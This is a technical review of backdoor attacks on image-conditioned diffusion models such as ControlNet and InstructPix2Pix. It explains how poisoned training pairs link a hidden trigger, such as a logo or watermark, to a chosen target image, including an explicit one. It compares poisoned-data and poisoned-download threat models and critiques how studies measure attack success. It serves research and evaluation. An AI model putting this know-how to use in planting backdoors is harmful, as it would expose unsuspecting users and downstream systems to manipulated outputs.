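# Backdoors in image-conditioned diffusion models: how often the trigger works and whether it can be seen

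## Image-conditioned diffusion models and backdoors

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. The best-known examples, such as Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, turn a written prompt into a picture. An image-conditioned diffusion model takes a picture as well as the prompt. This conditioning image may be a photograph to edit or a control map, which shows only structure, such as the edges of a scene, the distance of each point from the camera, the pose of a body or the outline of a region to fill. Someone planning a kitchen can draw the walls and windows as plain lines, type a description of the style, and get a realistic picture of a kitchen with the walls and windows in those places.

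An attacker can also hide a signal in the conditioning image. A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The target is the image, or the kind of content, that the attacker wants the triggered model to produce. Without the trigger, a backdoored model works normally. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models*, Chou (2023) claimed the first study of this risk in diffusion models, using models that take neither a prompt nor an image. Other researchers have since put triggers in text prompts, control maps and photographs. An attacker who uses a conditioning image needs the trigger to work and to go unnoticed.

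### Training on noise, generating from noise

Training begins with a finished picture. Stable Diffusion first compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a much smaller grid of numbers, 64 by 64, called a latent. The training program picks a noise level $t$ at random and mixes the latent $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

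The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so a low $t$ gives a slightly grainy picture and a high $t$ gives something close to pure static. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent, the noise level, the prompt $p$ and the conditioning image $c$, and has to predict the noise. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over many pictures and noise levels:

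$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, p, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) introduced this simple form. This form gives less weight to nearly clean pictures than the exact objective from the theory does, and more weight to very noisy ones, where the task is harder. The conditioning image also matters most for very noisy pictures, because they hold almost no information about the original picture and a good prediction has to rely on the prompt and $c$.

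Generation reverses this process. The *Tutorial on Diffusion Models for Imaging and Vision* (2024) describes how the program starts with a grid of pure noise and repeats one operation from the highest noise level to the lowest. At each step, it estimates the finished picture, blends that estimate with the current noisy version, and adds a little fresh noise. A decoder then turns the final latent into pixels. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt and conditioning image give a different picture each time, and a trigger that works on one run may fail on the next.

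### How ControlNet steers a frozen model

Stable Diffusion as first released takes only text as input. Retraining the whole model for each kind of control map would be expensive, and there is little data to train on. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) estimate in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the largest datasets for tasks such as pose or surface shape have about 100,000 examples, some 50,000 times fewer than the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Continued training on so little data can make a large model lose abilities it had. Their solution, ControlNet, leaves the large model unchanged and attaches a second network to it.

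Stable Diffusion has 12 encoder blocks that condense the noisy latent, a middle block, and 12 decoder blocks that build the noise prediction, with shortcuts (skip connections) from encoder to decoder. ControlNet copies the encoder blocks and the middle block. The originals stay frozen, and only the copies change during training. A small network of four layers converts the control map into a 64 by 64 grid of features, which then enters the copy. For a block $F$ with frozen weights $\Theta$ and copied weights $\Theta_c$, the combined output is

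$$y_c = F(x;\Theta) + Z\big(F(x + Z(c;\Theta_{z1});\Theta_c);\Theta_{z2}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the block's usual input, and $Z$ is a "zero convolution", a tiny layer whose weights all start at zero. The term before the plus sign is the frozen block's usual output. Everything after it is ControlNet's contribution, which equals zero at the start of training and grows as the copy improves. The program adds these contributions to the 12 skip connections and the middle block at every denoising step, so the control map influences the picture throughout generation.

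Software for running ControlNet usually lets the user multiply ControlNet's contribution by a number called the conditioning scale. At 0, neither the control map nor anything hidden in it affects the image. At 1, the contribution has the same strength as in training.

Two details of how ControlNet is trained matter for backdoors. First, Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the text prompts with empty strings so that the network would learn to recognize the scene's content from the control map instead. This improves the ControlNet, but presumably also makes the map a stronger channel for a trigger. Second, ControlNet added only about 23% to the memory and 34% to the time of each training step, training stayed stable with fewer than 50,000 examples, and for some tasks training on a single consumer graphics card gave results close to those of industrial models. Individuals can therefore train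 a ControlNet and share it as a separate file, and one percent of such a small training set can be a few hundred pictures.

### How an editing model takes a photograph

ControlNet usually depends on an extractor, a program such as an edge detector or pose estimator that computes the control map from a photograph. Editing models do not need one. *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022), which is built on Stable Diffusion, takes a photograph and an instruction such as "make it afternoon". It compresses the photograph with the same encoder it uses for its own latents and stacks the result on the noisy latent as extra input channels. The weights for those channels start at zero, much as in ControlNet, but here training adjusts the main model itself. A language model and Stable Diffusion together produced the training set of 454,445 instructions, each with images before and after the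 edit.

An editing model receives the photograph through an encoder, so any colour, texture or faint pattern that the encoder keeps can reach the network. Its trigger can therefore be a subtle change spread over the whole photograph. An edge-guided ControlNet receives an edge map, which keeps none of the colour and little of the texture, so its trigger has to appear as lines.

InstructPix2Pix lets users set two guidance scales. The image scale controls how closely the result keeps to the photograph, and the text scale controls how strongly it follows the instruction. At each denoising step, the model predicts the noise with and without the photograph, and with and without the instruction, and the program uses the scales to amplify the differences between these predictions. The image scale works roughly like the conditioning scale in ControlNet.

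### How poisoned examples teach a second behaviour

Suppose someone trains a ControlNet on 1,000 examples, each with a caption, an edge map and the photograph that the map came from. In 50 of them, an attacker draws a small checkerboard (the trigger) in the corner of the edge map and replaces the photograph with a picture of a yellow teapot (the target), leaving the caption unchanged. The poison rate, the share of training examples that contain both the trigger and the target, is 5%.

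Training then proceeds with the loss given above. On the 950 clean examples nothing has changed. On a poisoned example the program adds noise to the teapot, and the right answer is the noise whose removal leaves a teapot, even if the caption describes a street in the rain. A squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of the correct answers for that input:

$$\epsilon^*(z_t,t,p,c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\epsilon \mid z_t, t, p, c\,\right]$$

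That average leads to the teapot for edge maps with a checkerboard and to the usual photograph for all others. One set of weights can produce both results if the network can distinguish the two kinds of map.

The teapot is also easy to learn. When the target is a single fixed image $y$ (in compressed form), rearranging the mixing formula gives the correct noise: $\epsilon = (z_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The network needs to detect one pattern and apply one rule, which is far simpler than generating plausible streets from outlines. A target that is a *kind* of content, such as any picture of a teapot, is harder to learn because the output has to vary.

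After training, the model generates ordinary pictures from ordinary edge maps but generates a teapot when the map contains a checkerboard. A buyer who tests the model on a hundred of their own maps will find nothing wrong with it.

*GoodDiffusion* (2026), a paper on copyright protection, writes the same idea as a weighted sum, with $\pi$ for the poison rate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \pi\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{poisoned}}$$

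In that set-up, every clean example has a poisoned version, and $\pi$ sets the weight given to the poisoned versions. Drawing examples at random from a mixed set has the same effect on average when $\pi$ equals the poisoned share. Definitions vary, and *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of backdoors in image classifiers, divides the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones. The difference is small in the teapot case, where this gives 50/950, or 5.3%, instead of 5%, but for a half-poisoned set it gives 100% instead of 50%.

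Some attackers also change the training procedure, which they cannot do just by adding images to someone else's dataset. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, added a second loss that compares the decoded output with the target pixel by pixel, because the ordinary loss alone gave a much weaker attack. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety in diffusion models, describes an early attack that changed the noising process and another that used a separate "teacher" model to preserve normal behaviour on clean inputs.

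### Poisoned data and poisoned models

An attacker who poisons data plants examples containing the trigger and the target among pictures on the web or in a downloadable dataset. A victim who trains on these examples unknowingly builds a backdoor into their own model. The attacker does not control the training, so they cannot choose the loss, the number of training steps or the filters that the victim applies beforehand. Such attacks exist for text-to-image models. *BadAction* (2026), a paper on video generators, lists one that induces copyright breaches without changing the victim's fine-tuning procedure. It is less clear how much data an attacker would need. Slides by Vassilev on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology website give a figure of about 0.001% for poisoning that induces failures in generative systems, but they deal mostly with chatbots, and inducing some failure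 is easier than making a chosen picture appear in response to a trigger.

An attacker who distributes a poisoned model does the training, so unlike a data poisoner, they can choose any loss and any poison rate, make as many attempts as they need, and publish only the best one. IBM Research's *AI diffusion models can be tricked into generating manipulated images* describes a scenario in which the attacker downloads a pretrained model from a reputable source, tunes a backdoor into it and posts the result on another model-sharing site. This need not take much compute, since Chou found that a few passes of fine-tuning on a clean model could replace training from scratch.

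The damage can also reach people who never download the model. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Data-Chain Backdoor* that when developers use a backdoored diffusion model to produce training images for other systems, those images can pass the trigger on. *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* warns that one infected generator could spread a backdoor to many downstream models in the same way.

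When a user downloads a backdoored ControlNet, the backdoor is in the add-on, and the frozen base model remains genuine. Verifying the base model's file therefore does not verify the add-on.

Experiments often don't separate the threat of poisoned data from that of poisoned model downloads, because researchers who poison a dataset normally train the model on it too. A high success rate in such an experiment is good evidence that a poisoned download would work, but weaker evidence that poisoned data would, unless the researchers trained the model as an unsuspecting victim plausibly would have.

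### The photograph or the control map

An attacker can place a ControlNet trigger in either the photograph or the map extracted from it. ControlNet receives only the map, so a trigger in the photograph fails if the extractor, such as an edge detector, drops it. The advantage of marking the photograph is that people usually upload and share photographs rather than maps.

An attacker who marks the control map directly avoids this obstacle, because the pattern reaches the model exactly as drawn. But the attacker must either submit the map or persuade the user to work from a ready-made one, such as a pose from a shared collection. *Control ControlNet* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) injects backdoors into both the text prompt and the conditions themselves. It discusses edge images, depth maps and pose skeletons as conditions. The attack also alters the text encoder, which places it among the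 poisoned downloads. An editing model such as InstructPix2Pix takes the photograph directly, so there is no separate control map to mark.

Triggers also differ in form. The survey of image classifiers describes BadNets, which stamps the same small block of pixels in the same place on every image, and the Blended attack, which overlays a whole picture (Hello Kitty, in its example) at a chosen transparency. Other attacks compute a different pattern for each image. Trigger strength is how heavily the attacker applies the pattern, from 0 (absent) to 1 (full). If strength $s$ is defined as opacity, applying a pattern $k$ to an image $x$ gives $(1-s)\,x + s\,k$. If it is defined as amplitude, the result is $x + s\,k$. Half strength may look quite different under the two formulas, so two studies that both report 0.5 may not have used equally visible triggers.

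### Measures of similarity

Studies of these attacks compare a photograph with and without the trigger to argue that nobody would notice it. They compare the output with the target image to decide whether the attack worked. They also compare a backdoored model's outputs on clean inputs with those of a model without a backdoor, to show that the backdoor does no visible damage. Most of these comparisons use one or more of six measures.

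| Measure | What it computes | More alike when |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2$ over all $n$ pixel values | lower; 0 if identical |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | $10\log_{10}(M^2/\text{MSE})$ in decibels, where $M$ is the largest possible pixel value | higher |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | $\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$ in small windows, then averaged | higher; 1 if identical |
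| Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) | weighted distance between the two images' features inside a trained vision network | lower; 0 if identical |
| CLIP image similarity | $\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$, where $u$ and $v$ are the images' vectors from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions | higher; at most 1 |
| Fréchet inception distance (FID) | $\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$, from the means and covariances of network features in two sets of images | lower |

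In the SSIM formula, $\mu$ is the average brightness in a window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the brightness, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two images. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero.

MSE and PSNR give the same information on different scales, and neither depends on where in the image a change occurs. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a trigger that brightens every pixel by 5 levels has an MSE of 25 and a PSNR of about 34 decibels. A trigger that changes one percent of the pixels by 50 levels, all in one corner, has the same MSE and PSNR. Most people would miss the slight brightening, but many would notice the patch. The same difference also gives an MSE 65,025 times larger on a scale of 0 to 255 than on a scale of 0 to 1, so an MSE is hard to interpret without its scale.

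SSIM and LPIPS are meant to match human perception more closely. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, while LPIPS uses weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. The measures can still rank images differently. Chen and colleagues hid watermarks in photographs with three programs, VINE, StegaStamp and RoSteALS. VINE's photographs were the closest to the originals by PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, but the order of the other two programs depended on the measure. StegaStamp did better than RoSteALS on PSNR (31.9 against 28.4 decibels) and SSIM (0.927 against 0.876), while RoSteALS did better on LPIPS (0.031 against 0.055). If a paper reports only one of these measures, its trigger may therefore rank as less visible than another paper's on that measure but more visible on a different one.

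CLIP image similarity mainly measures whether two images show similar content. Two different photographs of teapots score high despite a large MSE, so the metric is useful when the backdoor's target is a kind of content but nearly useless for finding a faint trigger. FID compares whole sets of images, so it can indicate whether a backdoored model's ordinary output has drifted from a clean model's, but it can't assess a single image. FID values also depend on the number of images in each set, which makes them hard to compare across studies.

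## How attack success is counted

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that lead to the target. Pan and colleagues define it for ControlNet as

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C\big(M(\tilde x_i)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the backdoored model, $\tilde x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ triggered inputs, and $C$ is a test that gives 1 if the output counts as the target and 0 otherwise. For image classifiers, $C$ only has to check whether the output is the one label the attacker wants, such as "speed limit" for every road sign with a sticker on it. A generator outputs a picture, so researchers need a rule for deciding which pictures are close enough to the target. Two teams could apply different rules to the same pictures and report very different rates.

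Pan and colleagues put triggers in both the prompt and the control map, so their main ASR doesn't measure how well the map's trigger works alone. The formula also counts only one output per input, so it ignores repeated attempts with new starting noise. If the noise alone determines the outcome, an attacker with an ASR of 64% who can try three times will succeed at least once about 95% of the time ($1-0.36^3$).

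### An unspecified classifier

Pan and colleagues ran 1,000 triggered inputs and describe $C$ only as a classifier that can distinguish successful outputs. They don't specify how it works for their three kinds of target, which need different checks. The first target is a small picture, such as a cartoon bee, added to pixel art, and finding it takes a detector for small patches. The second is a dog where a clean model would draw a cat, which takes an animal classifier to recognize. The third is one specific picture of a hat, which has to be compared with the original. All three success rates are above 96%, but they may not measure the same thing.

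The errors depend on the classifier. A network that must choose between "cat" and "dog" will call some smeared animals dogs and count them as successes. A network that judges the picture as a whole may overlook a small bee and miss a real success. If researchers published these error rates, readers could correct for them. Suppose $C$ recognizes a share $s$ of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the failures. If the true success rate is $q$, then

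$$\text{ASR} = s\,q + f\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{\text{ASR}-f}{s-f}$$

If a classifier detects 95% of successful attacks ($s = 0.95$) and wrongly counts 2% of failed ones as successes ($f = 0.02$), a measured attack success rate (ASR) of 91% implies a true rate of about 96%, while a measured ASR of 5% implies about 3%. An imperfect classifier therefore tends to understate the success of strong attacks and overstate that of weak ones.

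### Two thresholds at once

Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, trained ControlNets to produce an explicit image when the edge map contained the outline of a small logo. They count an output $x$ as a success only if it passes two tests:

$$C(x)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad P_{\text{explicit}}(x)>0.7 \;\text{ and }\; S_{\text{CLIP}}(x,x_{\text{ref}})>0.7$$

$P_{\text{explicit}}$ is the score from an explicit-content detector, and $S_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the CLIP similarity between the output and a reference image. The similarity test is meant to exclude explicit pictures unrelated to the one the attacker chose.

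Lapid and Dubin, however, describe the reference image in two ways. They first call it the "original reference image" and say that it keeps the output consistent with the prompt, which suggests they mean the ordinary photograph from which the edge map was made. A few lines later they call it the "poison image", which suggests they mean the explicit target. A perfect copy of the target would pass the test if the reference is the target, but would probably fail if the reference is the photograph.

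Lapid and Dubin's results make sense only if the reference is the target. Every poisoned example had the same explicit picture as its target, and in one setting all the test outputs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, passed both tests. One explicit picture can hardly resemble 100 unrelated photographs. Even if the reference is the target, two figures conflict. For Stable Diffusion 2 on celebrity faces, at a 5% poison rate, 74% of the outputs passed, yet the triggered outputs' average CLIP similarity was only 0.61. If 74% were above 0.7, the rest would have to average below about 0.35, but no average they report is below 0.60, even for clean inputs. The two figures probably come from different images or different references.

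Requiring both tests can change the result a great deal. Suppose that a model produces 100 outputs from triggered inputs, and that 95 pass the content test, 70 pass the similarity test and 66 pass both:

| | Similar to the reference | Not similar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 66 | 29 | 95 |
| Not explicit | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The ASR is 95% if every explicit picture counts, 70% if every picture that resembles the reference counts, and 66% if a picture must meet both conditions. The 95% is the relevant figure for a website that wants to keep explicit pictures away from its users, because the 29 pictures that don't resemble the reference are still explicit. The 70% or the 66% is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the attacker controls the result. The 4 pictures that resemble the reference but were labelled "not explicit" may be mild versions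 of the target or mistakes by the detector.

Neither threshold is very strict. In Lapid and Dubin's results, the outputs from clean inputs have average CLIP similarities of 0.60 to 0.74. These figures probably compare the outputs with the source photographs. If so, 0.7 is roughly the similarity between a photograph and a new picture generated from its edges, and a different explicit picture with a composition similar to the target's could pass. But the detector may score a blurred or half-formed copy of the target below 0.7. Lapid and Dubin name their detector but don't report its error rates.

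When they vary settings such as trigger strength and conditioning scale, they report the average detector score instead of the ASR. An average of 0.7 could come from 70 outputs scoring 1 and 30 scoring 0, so that 70% pass the content test, or from all 100 scoring 0.7, so that none pass.

### Distance from a fixed picture

If the target is a single fixed picture, researchers can compare the output with it pixel by pixel. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, which covers backdoors in several families of diffusion model, count an output $\hat y$ as a success if its MSE from the target $y$ is below a threshold $\phi$:

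$$C(\hat y)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad \text{MSE}(y,\hat y)<\phi$$

Chen and colleagues adopted this rule for photo editing and set $\phi = 0.1$.

How strict the MSE threshold of 0.1 is depends on the pixel scale, which they don't state. On a scale from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.32, nearly a third of the range from black to white. Even a blank picture in the target's average colour could pass, because its MSE equals the variance of the target's pixels, which is 0.0625 for a target with a standard deviation of 0.25. On a scale from −1 to 1, every difference doubles and the MSE quadruples, so the same blank picture has an MSE of 0.25 and fails.

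Chen and colleagues' results suggest that they used the wider scale. With the VINE watermark as the trigger, 55.2% of outputs passed and the average MSE was 0.377. Passing outputs had an MSE below 0.1, so the failures must have averaged at least 0.72. On a scale from 0 to 1, that would be a typical error of 85% of the range from black to white, which is unlikely for ordinary edited photographs.

On the wider scale, the rule can reject outputs that anyone would recognize as the target. Suppose the target is 256 pixels wide, with a black left half and a white right half. If the output has the boundary 7 pixels too far to the right, 2.7% of its pixels are wrong by the full range. The MSE is then 0.11, which counts as a failure. The rule also doesn't work when the target is a kind of content rather than a specific image.

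A sensible threshold depends on the target as well. Chou and colleagues added a stop-sign trigger to the starting noise of a model that generates very small pictures, and trained it towards five different targets. These are their averages with the standard sampling method:

| Target | MSE, unpoisoned model | MSE, 5% poison rate | SSIM, 5% poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoShift | 0.148 | 0.068 | 0.44 |
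| Shift | 0.148 | 0.057 | 0.57 |
| Corner | 0.106 | 0.072 | 0.27 |
| Shoe | 0.338 | 0.166 | 0.42 |
| Hat | 0.241 | 0.080 | 0.65 |

On the scale of these figures, a threshold of 0.1 would be safe for Shoe, because an unpoisoned model's outputs are on average more than three times that distance from the target. For Corner, the unpoisoned average is 0.106, so some outputs would probably count as successes by accident. At a 5% poison rate, the Corner outputs average well below 0.1, although their structural similarity to the target is the lowest of the five. The Shoe outputs are structurally closer to their target but average well above 0.1. It would be fairer to set a separate threshold for each target, for example a quarter of the unpoisoned average.

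### Questions to a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words, so it can check for almost any kind of content. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use OpenAI's GPT-4o for this in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark with nine attacks and four defences. In their example, the prompt describes a furry cat in an orange suitcase, and the backdoor should turn the picture black and white. They ask GPT-4o whether the triggered output is a black-and-white photo, and count a "yes" as a success.

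Lin and colleagues also check whether the output matches the rest of the prompt. For an output from a clean input, they ask whether it contains a cat, a furry cat, a suitcase and an orange suitcase, and whether the cat is in the suitcase. Four "yes" answers out of five give an accuracy of 80%. Similar questions about the triggered output, without the one about colour, give the preservation success rate. This rate distinguishes a backdoor that changes only what the attacker wants from one that ruins the whole picture. For ControlNet, a similar question would be whether the triggered output still follows the edges or the pose.

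Lin and colleagues object to two older methods. One earlier study of text triggers trained a separate classifier for each of three targets, which takes time and must be repeated for every new target. Another used a ready-made image classifier whose labels were often more specific than the target, such as dog breeds when the target is any dog. Asking a vision-language model a question in plain words avoids both problems. But the model can answer wrongly, and if its provider changes or withdraws it, nobody can reproduce the scores exactly. A commercial model may also refuse to judge explicit pictures like Lapid and Dubin's target.

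The benchmark covers triggers in prompts and in the starting noise, but not in control maps. When the target is a fixed picture, it still uses only mean squared error (MSE) to measure success.

### Figures that an ASR needs beside it

A high ASR is evidence of a backdoor only if the same outputs are rare without the trigger and without the poisoned training. A complete experiment would apply the test $C$ in four situations:

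| Model | Inputs with the trigger | Inputs without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | ASR | Error attack rate (EAR) |
| Same training, no poisoned examples | Successes that need no backdoor | False alarms on ordinary pictures |

Chen and colleagues define the EAR with the same test as the ASR, applied to the clean inputs $x_i$:

$$\text{EAR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C\big(M(x_i)\big)$$

In one of their experiments, which used the RoSteALS watermark as the trigger and trained with the ordinary loss alone, the ASR was 34.2% and the EAR 30.1%. The target appeared almost as often without the trigger as with it, which cannot be seen from the ASR alone. With 1,000 test images, the 4-point gap is only about twice its standard error.

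The EAR also affects how soon someone discovers the backdoor. With an EAR of 1%, a buyer who tries 100 clean control maps has a 63% chance of seeing the target at least once. If only one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, even an EAR of 0.3% produces about 30 accidental targets for every intended one.

Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned model is a separate check, because a trigger can change the picture without any backdoor. A logo in the corner of an edge map also makes a clean ControlNet draw something there, and a loose test might count that as a success. Chou and colleagues provide this baseline as the unpoisoned MSE. Chen and colleagues give neither an ASR nor an EAR for the clean model, and Lapid and Dubin report no results for an unpoisoned ControlNet. As a partial substitute, their average detector score is close to zero at conditioning scales below 0.4, where ControlNet has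 little influence, even with the trigger present. This suggests that the detector probably doesn't mistake many ordinary pictures for explicit ones.

ASR also doesn't measure damage to ordinary use. Chen and colleagues trained two models with the StegaStamp watermark as the trigger, one with only a pixel-by-pixel loss and the other with that loss plus the ordinary one. The models' ASRs were 95.8% and 95.6%. But the first model scored only 0.154 on a CLIP measure of how well the edit matches the requested change, compared with 0.208 for the second and 0.207 for the original model.

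Pan and colleagues measure the damage as the relative increase in FID:

$$SL=\frac{\text{FID}(M_{\text{backdoored}})}{\text{FID}(M_{\text{clean}})}-1$$

The reported increase in FID, as a fraction of the clean model's FID, is 0.047 for cat faces, 0.254 for captioned everyday photographs and 0.469 for pixel art. A value of 0 means no loss of quality, and the pixel art value means that FID rose by about 47%. The fraction doesn't show the starting FID, so a rise from 10 to 14.7 and a rise from 100 to 147 both give 0.47.

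A backdoored model should be compared with a clean model that has had the same amount of training. In Chou and colleagues' NoShift experiment, the FID was lower (better) at a 5% poison rate than for the unpoisoned model, 8.1 against 11.5, presumably because of the extra fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues compare their models with the original released InstructPix2Pix, so their comparison also mixes the effect of the backdoor with that of further training. Lapid and Dubin conclude that clean outputs are indistinguishable from those of an unpoisoned model, but they report similarity scores only for models with poison rates of 1%, 5% or 10%, not for an unpoisoned one.

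### Sampling error

Lapid and Dubin tested each model on 100 images. Another 100 would have given a somewhat different ASR, even with the same model. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fit a measured rate $\hat p$ from $n$ images:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% Wilson score interval, $z = 1.96$. This interval suits backdoor results because it stays between 0 and 100% and still gives a usable range when every attempt succeeds or none does.

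| Measured rate | Images | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 100 | 54–73% |
| 91% | 100 | 84–95% |
| 91% | 1,000 | 89–93% |
| 100% | 50 | 93–100% |
| 100% | 100 | 96–100% |
| 0% | 1,000 | 0–0.4% |

A test on 100 images is too small to distinguish an ASR of 90% from one of 91%, but a difference between 64% and 91% is too large to be due to chance. An EAR of zero on 1,000 clean images is still consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 260.

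These intervals cover only the variation from the test images and the starting noise. Training is random too, and a second ControlNet trained on the same poisoned data might have a noticeably stronger or weaker backdoor. Chou and colleagues ran most of their experiments three times and averaged the results. Lapid and Dubin give one figure per setting with no measure of spread, so an unexpected difference in attack success between two of their poison rates may come from the training run instead of the poison rate.

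### Stopping at a perfect score

Lapid and Dubin trained for up to 100 passes through the data but stopped as soon as the ASR reached 100% on 50 validation images, which they kept separate from the training and test images. This stopping rule inflates the validation ASR. If a model's true success rate is 90%, the chance that it succeeds on all 50 images in a single check is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Over 100 independent checks, the chance of at least one perfect score is about 40%. Real checks are not independent, because they reuse the same images and the model changes between them, but stopping at the first perfect score still favours lucky results.

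It therefore matters which images the published ASRs come from. The paper's text defines the ASR on the validation set, but the caption of the results table refers to test sets. The table includes rates of 91% and 89%, which the 50 validation images cannot produce because each image counts for 2 percentage points. The rates presumably come from the 100 test images, which played no part in the decision to stop. If so, they are a fair estimate for Lapid and Dubin's final model.

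That model may still differ from one that a victim would train. Only someone who knows the trigger can stop training at a perfect ASR, and a victim with a poisoned dataset doesn't know it. The victim would stop when ordinary pictures looked good or the budget ran out, and the backdoor could then be weaker or stronger. Lapid and Dubin's threat model assumes an attacker who takes no part in training, but they also assume that users download finished ControlNets. Their stopping rule suits a poisoned download. For poisoned data, a better test would fix the length of training in advance, or choose it by the quality of clean outputs, and then measure the ASR once.

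### One fixed target or varied content

In Lapid and Dubin's experiments, every successful attack should produce the same picture. A hundred triggered edge maps therefore test a hundred times whether the network detects the logo, but they test its ability to generate explicit content on only one example, which it can memorize. A high ASR is good evidence that the trigger activates the backdoor, but weak evidence that an attacker could make the model produce new explicit pictures that fit each user's prompt and edges.

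The result may also depend on the choice of target picture. With the same trigger and a 5% poison rate, Chou and colleagues found that the average MSE fell to a third of its unpoisoned value for the Hat target, but only to about two thirds for Corner. Chen and colleagues found that the ASR stayed stable as they added more pairs of watermark messages and targets to one model. Their result is therefore less likely to depend on one favorable picture, although each message still produces a fixed picture.

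A backdoor meant to produce varied content needs a different test, because there is no single picture to compare its outputs with. For Pan and colleagues' backdoor that turns cats into dogs, a useful experiment would check whether each output is a dog, whether the dogs differ from one another, and whether they still follow the depth map. The first check alone is not enough, because a model that always produced the same dog would have an ASR of 100%.

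## Measured success in ControlNet: edges, pose, depth and masks

Two teams have measured how often a trigger in a control map activates a backdoor in ControlNet. Lapid and Dubin (July 2025, revised November 2025) put a logo in the corner of a photograph so that its outline appears in the edge map. The logo activates the backdoor without any special wording in the prompt. In a paper accepted at the neural-network conference ICONIP 2024, Pan and colleagues put triggers in the control map, an input image and the prompt at the same time. Pan and colleagues' main success rates are all above 96%, while Lapid and Dubin's reportedly range from 8% to 100%.

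### The two experiments

Lapid and Dubin used 1,000 training images and 100 test images from each of two datasets, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ (high-resolution portraits of celebrities). To make a poisoned example, they added the logo to a photograph, recomputed its edge map, and paired the new map with one fixed explicit picture. The logo covers about 10% of the image. In a 512-by-512-pixel picture, that is a square about 162 pixels wide, nearly a third of the picture's width. They trained separate ControlNets at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and left the underlying Stable Diffusion model unchanged.

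Pan and colleagues ran three experiments, each with a different kind of control map and a different target, and tested each backdoor on 1,000 triggered inputs:

| Images | Control map | Trigger phrase in the prompt | Target | ASR, all triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel art | Edges | "pixlated image" | A small cartoon bee added to the picture | 97.6% |
| Cat faces | Depth | "kitty" | A dog instead of a cat | 96.9% |
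| Captioned everyday photographs | Mask | "picture" | One specific picture of a hat | 99.1% |

Pan and colleagues typically poisoned 5% of the training data. The July 2024 version of their paper lists 5,000 images for the cat experiment, so about 250 would have been poisoned. The figure for pixel art is misprinted as "2,0000", which could mean 2,000 or 20,000.

In Lapid and Dubin's experiments, the logo has to remain in the edge detector's output, while Pan and colleagues add the map's trigger directly to the map.

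### Edge maps with a logo

Lapid and Dubin first tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2. The two rows for Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor, are second-hand, taken from Papernotes' *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion*, a third-party summary of the revised paper.

| Photographs | Base model | ASR at 1% poison rate | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
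| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion XL | 8% | 61% | 78% |
| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |
| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion XL | 11% | 100% | 84% |

Lapid and Dubin's abstract reports an ASR of 90–98% at a poison rate of 1%. Three of their six edge models fall in this range at that rate. The model for portraits on Stable Diffusion 1.5 reaches 64%, and the two Stable Diffusion XL models are far below the range. The six models average 60% at a poison rate of 1%, 88% at 5% and 90% at 10%. A poison rate of 1% is therefore sometimes enough for a reliable backdoor, and 5% usually is.

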